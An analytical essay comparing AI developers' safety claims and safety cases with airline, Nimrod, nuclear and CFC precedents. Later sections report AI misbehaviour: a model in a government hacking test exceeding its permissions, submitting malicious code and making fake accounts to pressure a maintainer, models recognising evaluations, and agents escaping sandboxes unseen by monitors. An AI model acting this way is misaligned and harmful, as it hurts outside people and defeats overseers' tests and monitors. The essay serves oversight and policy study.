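Airlines almost never mention this record in their advertisements. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, cites research by historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines of the 1930s had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. During a wave of hijackings and bomb threats in the 1980s, Pan Am broke this taboo by telling passengers how secure it was. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that this convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

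Gioino thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake by presenting itself as the safe AI company, which reminds people that AI may be dangerous. She cites polls in which most Americans distrust AI. Amodei replies that people are disappointed because AI has not yet delivered enough of its promised benefits. The polls don't show which explanation is right, because they measure distrust but not its causes.

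Airlines do not need to advertise their safety because others check it. Passengers know that the government licensed the pilot and certified the aircraft, and that investigators will publish the cause of any crash. If AI developers stopped making safety claims, the public would have much less to go on. But not advertising safety does make it easier to share safety information, because a company that does not sell itself as safer than its rivals loses no advantage by telling them about a hazard. Anthropic, which uses its reputation for safety to attract business customers, would lose part of its advantage by doing so.

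### Lending out the regulator's job

A government that wanted to certify AI models would soon have the FAA's problem. Most of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them, at salaries no agency can match, so officials would be tempted to let those employees do the checking. The FAA's principle was to delegate the review of familiar technology and handle anything new itself. A government that followed this principle could delegate little of the review of frontier AI, because so much about each model is new. Evaluators who work inside a developer but answer to someone else would be a better way to use its knowledge, provided the developer cannot punish them for reporting problems.

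An AI developer may reason as Boeing did about pilots, accepting a weak safeguard in an agent because a person is supposed to notice errors and step in. That person may be supervising dozens of agents and may not know what they can do. The developer should measure how often ordinary users catch a serious error amid their usual distractions before it counts them as protection. It should also repeat the analysis whenever it gives the agent more power, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS.

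The comparison with AI developers fails after an accident, because harm from AI can be harder to detect and trace. Nobody could overlook the loss of an airliner, and flight recorder data led investigators to MCAS within weeks. OpenAI, by contrast, said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. A chatbot's harmful answer may leave no trace outside the developer's records, and it can be hard to prove that the answer caused the harm.

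Within days of the second crash, governments grounded all 387 MAX aircraft, and most travelers flew on other planes. A developer could shut down a model on its own computers even faster, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. No US agency has clear power to order a model shut down, as the FAA has to ground aircraft. Foreign regulators could act before the United States, as they did in March 2019. They could keep a dangerous model away from their own citizens, but could not stop the developer from running it in its home country.

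## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the danger

Boeing's employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, under delegated certification. In Britain's most dangerous industries, a company more often has to convince somebody else that its system is safe. It does this with a safety case: a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers have adopted the idea. BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, did most of the work on a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. The safety case missed a fire hazard that killed 14 people in 2006.

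### How a safety case works

The author starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides the British armed forces, contains a worked example. Its top claim is that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a particular kind of operation in a particular environment. For that to be true, the aircraft must be fit to fly and people must fly it safely, which takes competent crews and sound orders. Here is a simplified version of that last part, with the assumptions spelled out:

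| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Crews are trained for the task | Course records and instructors' certificates | The course covers what the task requires |
| Crews have flown recently enough | Logbooks, and proof that supervisors check them monthly | The logbooks are accurate |
| The orders protect against the hazards | The orders, and reviews of them | Somebody has identified every credible hazard |

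The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Logbooks prove little if nobody checks them, so the second row also requires proof of the checks. The last assumption is the most dangerous, because a hazard nobody has thought of does not appear anywhere in the table. The argument holds only for the stated use, so if the air force starts refueling the aircraft in flight, it has to go through the argument again.

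### From fixed rules to the operator's own argument

British safety law once consisted mostly of detailed rules that officials wrote for particular industries in response to accidents. A company could obey all of them and still face a danger that no rule covered. Nuclear operators have had to produce safety cases since 1965. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals for all employers and let them decide how to meet those goals, but it did not require safety cases.

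On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations made them compulsory in 1992. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, report that Cullen thought operators should write safety cases mainly to assure themselves that they had looked for the dangers systematically, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

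As in drug approval, the company bears the burden of proof. But a drug company has to run controlled trials, whereas a company making a safety case can largely choose what kind of proof to offer.

The Ministry of Defence adopted safety cases in the 1990s and required them for military aircraft from September 2002. The ministry both operated and regulated the aircraft, so it did not have to convince any outside authority.

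### The loss of XV230

On September 2, 2006, the Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refueling in flight. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refueling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in beside a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines. Designers had created this danger in three steps. They installed the pipe in about 1969. In about 1979 they added an air-conditioning system that kept the pipe hot during flight, and in about 1989 they fitted permanent refueling equipment.

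If Haddon-Cave was right about the fuel, nothing broke and neither the mechanics nor the crew made a mistake. The overflow valve and the pipe worked as designed, so looking for worn parts would not have revealed the danger. A careful safety case should have revealed it, because a safety case has to cover what could go wrong even when everything works.

Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave's review had no statutory powers, was based in ministry offices and included some ministry staff. But Haddon-Cave severely criticized the ministry and named individuals, which Pennington takes as proof of his independence.

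### What the authors got wrong

BAE carried out the first two phases of the safety case and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, finishing in 2005. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. Several statements in the safety case were simply false:

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment to detect and put out fires protected the area | There was none |
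| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings were leaking about once every two weeks by 2006 |

Listing fire equipment that didn't exist was probably the worst of these errors, because it gave readers less reason to worry about a fire. Crews and mechanics could have quickly corrected most of the table. But according to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, none of those at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

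Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this thought they were only documenting what they already knew. But the permanent refueling equipment had been there for only about half that time, and the air force had been flying the aircraft much harder since the late 1990s, so the early years were a poor guide to the current risk. Haddon-Cave also thought that a burst hot-air pipe on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

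BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open", with no adequate answer to them, and 30 percent "unclassified", with no rating of their severity. The hot pipe, Hazard H73, was in both groups. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, at meetings in 2004 BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell them how many hazards remained.

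Either QinetiQ or the ministry could have found this out by reading BAE's reports. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry had put a fairly junior employee in charge, and its team did not read the reports carefully. The team accepted the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation and later rated Hazard H73 "tolerable". At the time, the ministry's logistics organization was trying to cut costs by 20 percent in five years, and Haddon-Cave thought this had distracted it from safety.

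The failure therefore combined self-persuasion with concealment. Most of the people involved seem to have sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe. That belief may have made it easier to hide unfinished paperwork, because they would not have expected anyone to get hurt.

### BAE's response and the reforms

BAE first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This was partly fair, because most of the wreckage had disappeared and an earlier inquiry had considered a leaking coupling as likely as an overflow. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot pipe had ignited the fuel, and the safety case was wrong about that pipe however the fuel reached it.

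In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly, apologized unreservedly and said it had already made improvements. It did not respond to the finding that it had deliberately withheld the number of open hazards. Two weeks later its chairman, Dick Olver, remarked that the review had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), a press release by Campaign Against Arms Trade, which opposes the company. More interviews might have clarified what people intended, but would not have changed the fact that hazards were left open.

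Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had become long, obscure documents written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. He suspected that some were long mainly to justify the consultants' fees. Cullen had found similar faults in railway safety cases in 2001. One witness complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

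Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, and give crews and mechanics a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009), *Nimrod Review*. It set up a separate military aviation regulator but kept the name "safety case". The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates civilian reactors, put his list of shortcomings in safety cases in its guide for inspectors.

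### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think it is. Competitive debaters persuaded themselves in 15 minutes, and the Nimrod safety case took four years, so the engineers working on it had much longer to do the same.

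Defenders of safety cases reply that anyone who approves a dangerous system relies on some argument, and that others can find the gaps in that argument only if somebody writes it down. The Military Aviation Authority compares someone writing a safety case to a defense lawyer whose case has to survive cross-examination, except that the aircraft is presumed guilty. Written arguments can expose gaps in principle. The claim about the Nimrod's fire equipment was in writing, so anyone could have disproved it by looking inside the aircraft.

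But nobody did look, so the reply holds only if the reviewers are good. Tim Kelly, who developed much of the theory of safety cases at the University of York, warned in 2008 that many people had learned to write them but too few to challenge them. Reviewers also need a reason to reject a bad safety case. QinetiQ's advice to the ministry was worthless because nothing in the arrangement made QinetiQ read the reports first.

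### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases prevent major accidents. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea oil industry and stopped after safety cases became compulsory. That is encouraging, but companies had many other reasons to be more careful after Piper Alpha. Chance could also explain a long gap between rare disasters. If they had kept happening once every 20 years on average, there would still be about a 23 percent chance of none between 1992 and 2021.

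In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier publications and on interviews with practitioners, who mostly approve of them. Better evidence is hard to get because most safety cases are confidential, and no company will build the same railway with and without one to compare the results. All three researchers work on safety cases at York, so they had little to gain from calling the evidence poor.

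They add that a safety case should be compared with other ways of spending the same money. One alternative is a detailed technical standard, which would at least have required an inspector to check for a fire extinguisher.

### Safety cases for AI

In 2024 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, known as GovAI, proposed that AI developers write a safety case before major decisions such as releasing a model. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch what one might contain:

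| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | A model open to anyone with a free account, with another AI system reporting suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Tests of dangerous abilities, expert advice on where to set the limits, and reports by outside testers |

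One team would write the safety case, another would review it, and senior managers would make the decision. A regulator could also require developers to submit the case. The sample case would expire after a certain amount of further progress or training, so it would not sit unused on a shelf as the Nimrod's did.

Buhl and colleagues do not say that this sample would be good enough, and its objective is extremely demanding. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, the developer would have to show that even a model with that ability had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing such a disaster. Tests of what the model can do cannot establish that second probability.

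They prefer safety cases to fixed rules mainly because AI changes quickly and developers know more about it than regulators do. But they concede that outsiders can check compliance with a rule more easily, and that a reviewer who relies on judgment has more room to favor a company. They add that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable safety case for much more capable systems. If the developer has to prove safety, it should not deploy such a system until somebody knows how to make that case. In Britain a regulator can enforce this by refusing a license to an offshore platform or nuclear plant, but an American AI developer would have to decide for itself not to deploy.

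### The critique from York

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case while designing the system and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not just because test flights did not crash. An AI developer could likewise record how it chose its training methods to limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Feakins and colleagues warn that without such evidence, AI safety cases may become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision already made.

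The Hugging Face attack supports their criticism, because it happened before the release decision that most AI safety cases are about. But evidence from the design stage would be weaker for AI than for aircraft, because nobody can yet calculate what aims a training method will produce, whereas an engineer can calculate how much stress a wing will bear.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal that developers review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They point out that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases and that the ministry rejected them. They are right about the history, but the ministry's decision is weak evidence against having a second team look for flaws in the first team's argument. Having a second team do this is a direct remedy for confirmation bias.

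### How developers' risk reports compare

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's published risk reports have most of the parts a safety case needs: a claim about particular models, an argument for it, and test results. Most industrial safety cases are confidential, so Anthropic is more open than many older companies. METR has also challenged Anthropic's methods, which is much more than QinetiQ did for the Nimrod.

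The reports still have weaknesses. Anthropic's 2025 verdict on sabotage put no number on the risk, so it is hard to say what evidence would disprove it. The company's reliance on experience with earlier models could become a version of the "safe anyway" assumption. The reports also mainly assess existing models, although Anthropic's argument about the incentives in training begins to address what the York researchers want.

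Length is also a problem, because the people who most need the conclusions of a 186-page report may not reach them. A developer could begin its report with a list of unresolved hazards, and ask the engineers who run its test environments to check the list against their records of escapes and near misses. If BAE had been required to put "40 percent of hazards open" on the first page, a reviewer who read only that page would have known that the work was unfinished.

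## Where the precedents fit AI developers and where they fail

AI developers most resemble the older companies in that they hold the evidence about their own products. The biggest difference is that AI developers talk more openly about the possibility of disaster.

| Case | What the company or agency claimed | What hung on the claim | Who held the evidence | How quickly harm would show | What checked the claim |
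|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Nobody has proved that smoking causes disease | Sales, freedom from regulation, defense in lawsuits | Outside doctors on cancer, the companies on low-tar cigarettes | Decades | Lawsuits that released internal papers |
| Leaded gasoline | Exhaust contains too little lead to hurt the public | The market for the additive | Mostly the maker | Years to decades | An outside geochemist, then a regulator |
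| US nuclear power | A disastrous accident is extremely unlikely | Licenses and insurance | Utilities and the government | At once, but rarely | Outside reviewers and the Three Mile Island accident |
| Japanese nuclear power | A severe accident cannot happen | Permits and local consent | Mostly the utility | At once, but rarely | The 2011 accident |
| Nuclear waste | A repository will open in time | Reactor licenses | Anyone could see the date pass | Decades | Courts |
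| Vioxx | The other drug explains the gap in heart attacks | Billions of dollars in sales | Merck and the FDA | Months, but hidden among ordinary heart attacks | A trial with a placebo group |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots can cope if the new software misfires | Certification and cheap pilot training | Boeing | At once | Two crashes |
| Nimrod | The aircraft is acceptably safe | Permission to keep flying | BAE and the ministry, though crews could have checked much of it | Suddenly, after years of flying | A fatal fire and the inquiry that followed |
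| AI developers | Current models are low risk, safeguards are adequate, alignment can keep pace | Customers, staff and political tolerance, but no license | Mostly the developer | Days for an attack, unknown for hidden misalignment | So far, incidents, lawsuits and some outside tests |

### What the failures have in common

Someone inside the company often knew the damaging fact before the public did. TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters, and a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. In those cases, the fact mainly needed to reach somebody who would act on it, and more research was less important. With leaded gasoline and Vioxx, nobody could settle the safety question until a researcher produced new evidence.

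AI developers could fail to use what they know, or they could lack the knowledge they need. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, which would be the first kind of failure. An example of the second is that no existing test can reliably establish whether a model has hidden aims, so even a whistleblower could not reveal the answer.

Companies also tended to test their products while only guessing how people would behave when using them. Cigarette makers measured tar with a machine, and Purdue measured how slowly the body absorbed a whole tablet. Boeing assumed that pilots would react in four seconds. A developer that counts on a busy employee to catch an AI agent's mistakes makes the same kind of guess.

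Checks on a company worked best when the checker had evidence the company had not selected and could act on it without proving harm. The outside safety board of the last Vioxx trial had both. Doll and Hill had excellent evidence but no power to act on it, and cigarette sales continued. Japan's nuclear regulator could act on Hamaoka, but it saw only the earthquake simulations that Chubu chose to submit. Regulators also rely on honest company records every day, but these examples are mostly failures, so we cannot tell from them how often that reliance goes wrong.

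METR's latest review of Anthropic had neither advantage. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced that evaluators will get more access. But because Anthropic held a veto, as Ethyl did over the Bureau of Mines, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review to appear.

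Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of audit, ranked by how little the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody yet has the technical means or the organization to carry out audits at the top two levels.

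### Whether warnings make reassurance more credible

The leaders of several AI developers have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have given similar warnings.

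People tend to trust an admission that goes against the speaker's own interest. A mechanic who says an old car is not worth repairing gives up a sale, so customers may believe him when he recommends new brakes. By the same reasoning, a developer that warns that AI could cause human extinction may seem too honest to exaggerate the safety of its current models.

This works only if careless developers are less likely than careful ones to give the warning. Suppose a customer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless about its safety claims. If 80 percent of careful developers warn of catastrophe and only 20 percent of careless ones do, the warning raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50 to 80 percent. If 80 percent of both groups give the warning, the chance stays at 50 percent.

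Careless developers seem to have little reason to withhold the warning. The heads of three rival companies have given it, and Anthropic's shares rose after it included the warning in its prospectus, which legally had to disclose material risks anyway. The warning is also about future systems, whoever builds them, so a developer can give it sincerely and still be wrong about the model it sells this year.

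An admission about a particular model is better evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines how its model Claude Mythos 5 behaved in a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organizations. A company that cared only about sales would have preferred not to discuss something so specific and embarrassing. But AISI had already made the incident public in August, so Anthropic was not revealing a secret.

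The general warnings therefore add little to the narrower assurances, but a developer that talks publicly about catastrophe is less likely than TEPCO was to assume that no severe accident can occur.

### What a clean test record can show

A developer may report that a model went through thousands of tests without a dangerous failure. If the model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that fits a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

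(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent 3,000 times in a test environment and it never tries to escape. The developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the agent tries to escape in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs. If customers start a million runs a day, that rate still allows up to about 1,000 escape attempts a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million runs without an attempt. If Mythos 5 had behaved well in all 43 of AISI's runs, AISI could have ruled out only failure rates above about 7 percent.

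The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand slight variations on one prompt may all miss the same weakness, so they provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 different tests.

It also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. When a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools, the rate may change, and the old trials no longer count in full. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want its conclusions to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

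Finally, the model has to behave in tests as it does in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and 10 percent of real ones. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it doesn't. In 3,000 test runs, there would be about 120 in which it didn't suspect a test, so it would have about a 30 percent chance of never misbehaving. If it never did, the formula would put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but the rate in real use would be 9 in 1,000.

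A model's awareness that it may be in a test may not change its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's automated audits linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema found almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

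Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent for an AI model that recognizes tests. The cars' software detected emissions tests and cut pollution mainly during them. But engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could find it and the company could remove it. An AI model can develop the ability to recognize tests without an engineer programming it to, and nobody can simply delete that ability.

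Developers could rely less on tests if they could watch their models closely in use. They commonly have a second AI system, called a monitor, read what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down. AISI found that this too is getting harder. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives these results:

| What AISI measured | Earlier models | A recent model |
|---|---|---|
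| Hardest math problems solved without written working, by how long a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to escape a weak simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

A model that can solve harder problems without writing anything down leaves the monitor less to read. The 45 percent escape figure comes from a test in which researchers told the models to escape, switched off Mythos 5.2's safeguards, and let the monitor see only its actions. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. A newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name, scored 32 percent.

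These results show that the absence of alerts from a monitor is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though they do not measure how often models try to escape when nobody asks them to. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

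### When there may be no second accident

Most of the older industries became safer by learning from disasters, which led to safeguards such as drug approval and the peer inspection of American nuclear plants. Learning this way requires enough people and institutions to survive the accident and write new rules, and too few might survive the worst outcomes that AI developers warn about.

Most AI accidents would be much smaller, and people can learn from those. During the AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. The institute published a report on the incident, improved its isolation and monitoring, and then investigated why the model acted this way. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in hacking tests, and has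 since stopped doing so.

Near misses are most useful if small failures have the same causes as large ones, which may not be true of AI. When a weak model tries something forbidden, its developer usually notices and can train the behavior away. That training might make a stronger model safe, or it might produce one that misbehaves only when it is likely to succeed. In either case, the developer would see fewer incidents.

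Ozone depletion is a closer precedent for a danger of this kind, because there is only one atmosphere and the damage takes decades to repair. It is also the best-known case in which a company promised to give up a profitable product if evidence showed it was harmful.

### DuPont's promise

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

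On June 30, 1975, DuPont advertised in *The New York Times* that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's strategy, quotes the advertisement. It adds that DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "utter nonsense" that summer.

DuPont decided for itself what counted as reputable evidence. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) reports that the company set a tough standard and challenged Rowland at every turn. In the early 1980s some scientists thought ozone damage would be modest if CFC production stayed flat, and DuPont assured them that the market was mature. But production was growing by about 7 percent a year, which DuPont says it did not realize until 1986.

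The promise would also be much easier to keep if DuPont had a substitute to sell. It spent $15 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, then nearly stopped after Ronald Reagan's election made further regulation unlikely. The chemicals it had found were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In September 1986, DuPont said publicly that neither the market nor government policy had given it enough incentive to commercialize substitutes, and that with the right incentives it could introduce them in volume within about five years.

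By then British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and DuPont had come to support international limits. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about 2000. In February 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on March 4. He wrote that the company stood by its 1975 commitment but that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions".

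Later that month, a scientific panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7 to 3 percent of its ozone. Less than a week later, and about three weeks after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs. DuPont gave no timetable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, although Linden later described the announcement as a pledge to leave the business by 2000.

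Heckert said afterwards that DuPont had not hesitated once it saw hard evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, agree that the panel's report prompted the announcement but argue that DuPont had effectively made the decision in 1986. By then its main CFCs were barely profitable, and it expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, with few rivals skilled enough to make them. But customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict every producer. It had seen US manufacturers lose an estimated 20 percent of the world market after the United States banned CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s and some other countries did not.

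DuPont still took a risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the main substitutes were at least five years away and might fail their safety tests, as one promising solvent had just done.

The world needed less of these chemicals than DuPont had hoped to sell. Governments have ended 99 percent of the production of ozone-destroying substances. But Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) found in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that only about 15 percent of the old uses switched to similar chemicals. For the rest, people changed to different technology, prevented leaks or did without. The delay was harmful because manufacturers made nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988.

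### Whether an AI developer would keep such a promise

DuPont had the same promise in 1975 and 1988, but very different reasons to keep it:

| | DuPont in 1975 | DuPont in March 1988 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | "Reputable evidence" | "Reputable evidence" | Mostly results of the developer's own tests |
| Who decided whether it was enough | DuPont | DuPont, after an outside panel reported | Mostly the developer |
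| What the company could sell instead | Nothing ready | Costlier substitutes, about five years away | Older or weaker models |
| What rivals had to do | Nothing | Cut production under a treaty | Nothing comparable |

Dave and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their model release decisions to internal capability thresholds. These thresholds are more precise than "reputable evidence", but the developer still runs most of the tests and interprets the results. It can also change the promise, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause.

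An AI developer has no safer product ready to sell that would earn it more money. The nearest equivalent would be a highly capable model whose alignment outsiders could verify. A company that could build one would gain from a law requiring every developer to do the same, much as DuPont gained from the Montreal Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and companies that gain in this way coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Nobody can yet build such a model, so for now a developer that stopped would mostly lose sales.

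In 1982, DuPont's research budget was a better guide to whether it would keep its promise than its advertisement was. AI developers can be judged the same way. A company that expects to stop when its models become dangerous should be funding the work that would let it start again safely, and should keep funding it when regulation looks unlikely.

Competition makes the promise harder to keep than it was for DuPont. Hatz surveys a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and more spending on safety can raise the risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner. Hatz also surveys a study by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project that even extreme secrecy would leave rivals close behind. A leading developer that stopped to work on safety would therefore have little time before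 rivals caught up.

Governments face the same problem. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead and rejected it. China might see an American proposal to pause AI the same way. The Montreal Protocol overcame some of this resistance by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it and later by paying poorer countries' extra costs. A handful of companies dominated CFC production, as a handful now dominate frontier AI. But CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and measuring a chemical plant's output is easier than finding out what another country's computers are doing.

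### The case against these comparisons

Hatz collects the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas people use AI throughout the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, private organizations do much of the research, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and it is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, but she reviewed only work that draws lessons from nuclear history, which makes that conclusion more likely. Scholars who saw no lessons for AI in that history would have had little reason to write about it.

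Some of these objections are weaker against the history of corporate safety claims, because private companies also made cigarettes and leaded gasoline, and experts disagreed about their dangers too. The objections that AI has many uses and changes rapidly remain strong, especially against the comparison with drug trials.

A different objection is that AI is less exceptional than its developers say. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people should expect AI to affect society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They would deal with catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from damage. They think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse. If they are right, the older industries are a better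 guide than the differences above suggest, because there will be time to learn from accidents and correct the rules.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct for the opposite reason, arguing that AI is so unusual that the United States and its allies cannot safely slow their defenses while their adversaries improve their means of attack.

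The incidents of July 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems, AISI investigated its own failed test, and both incidents led to security changes. But people can recover from a failure only after they notice it, and AISI's results suggest that the next generation of agents will be harder to catch.
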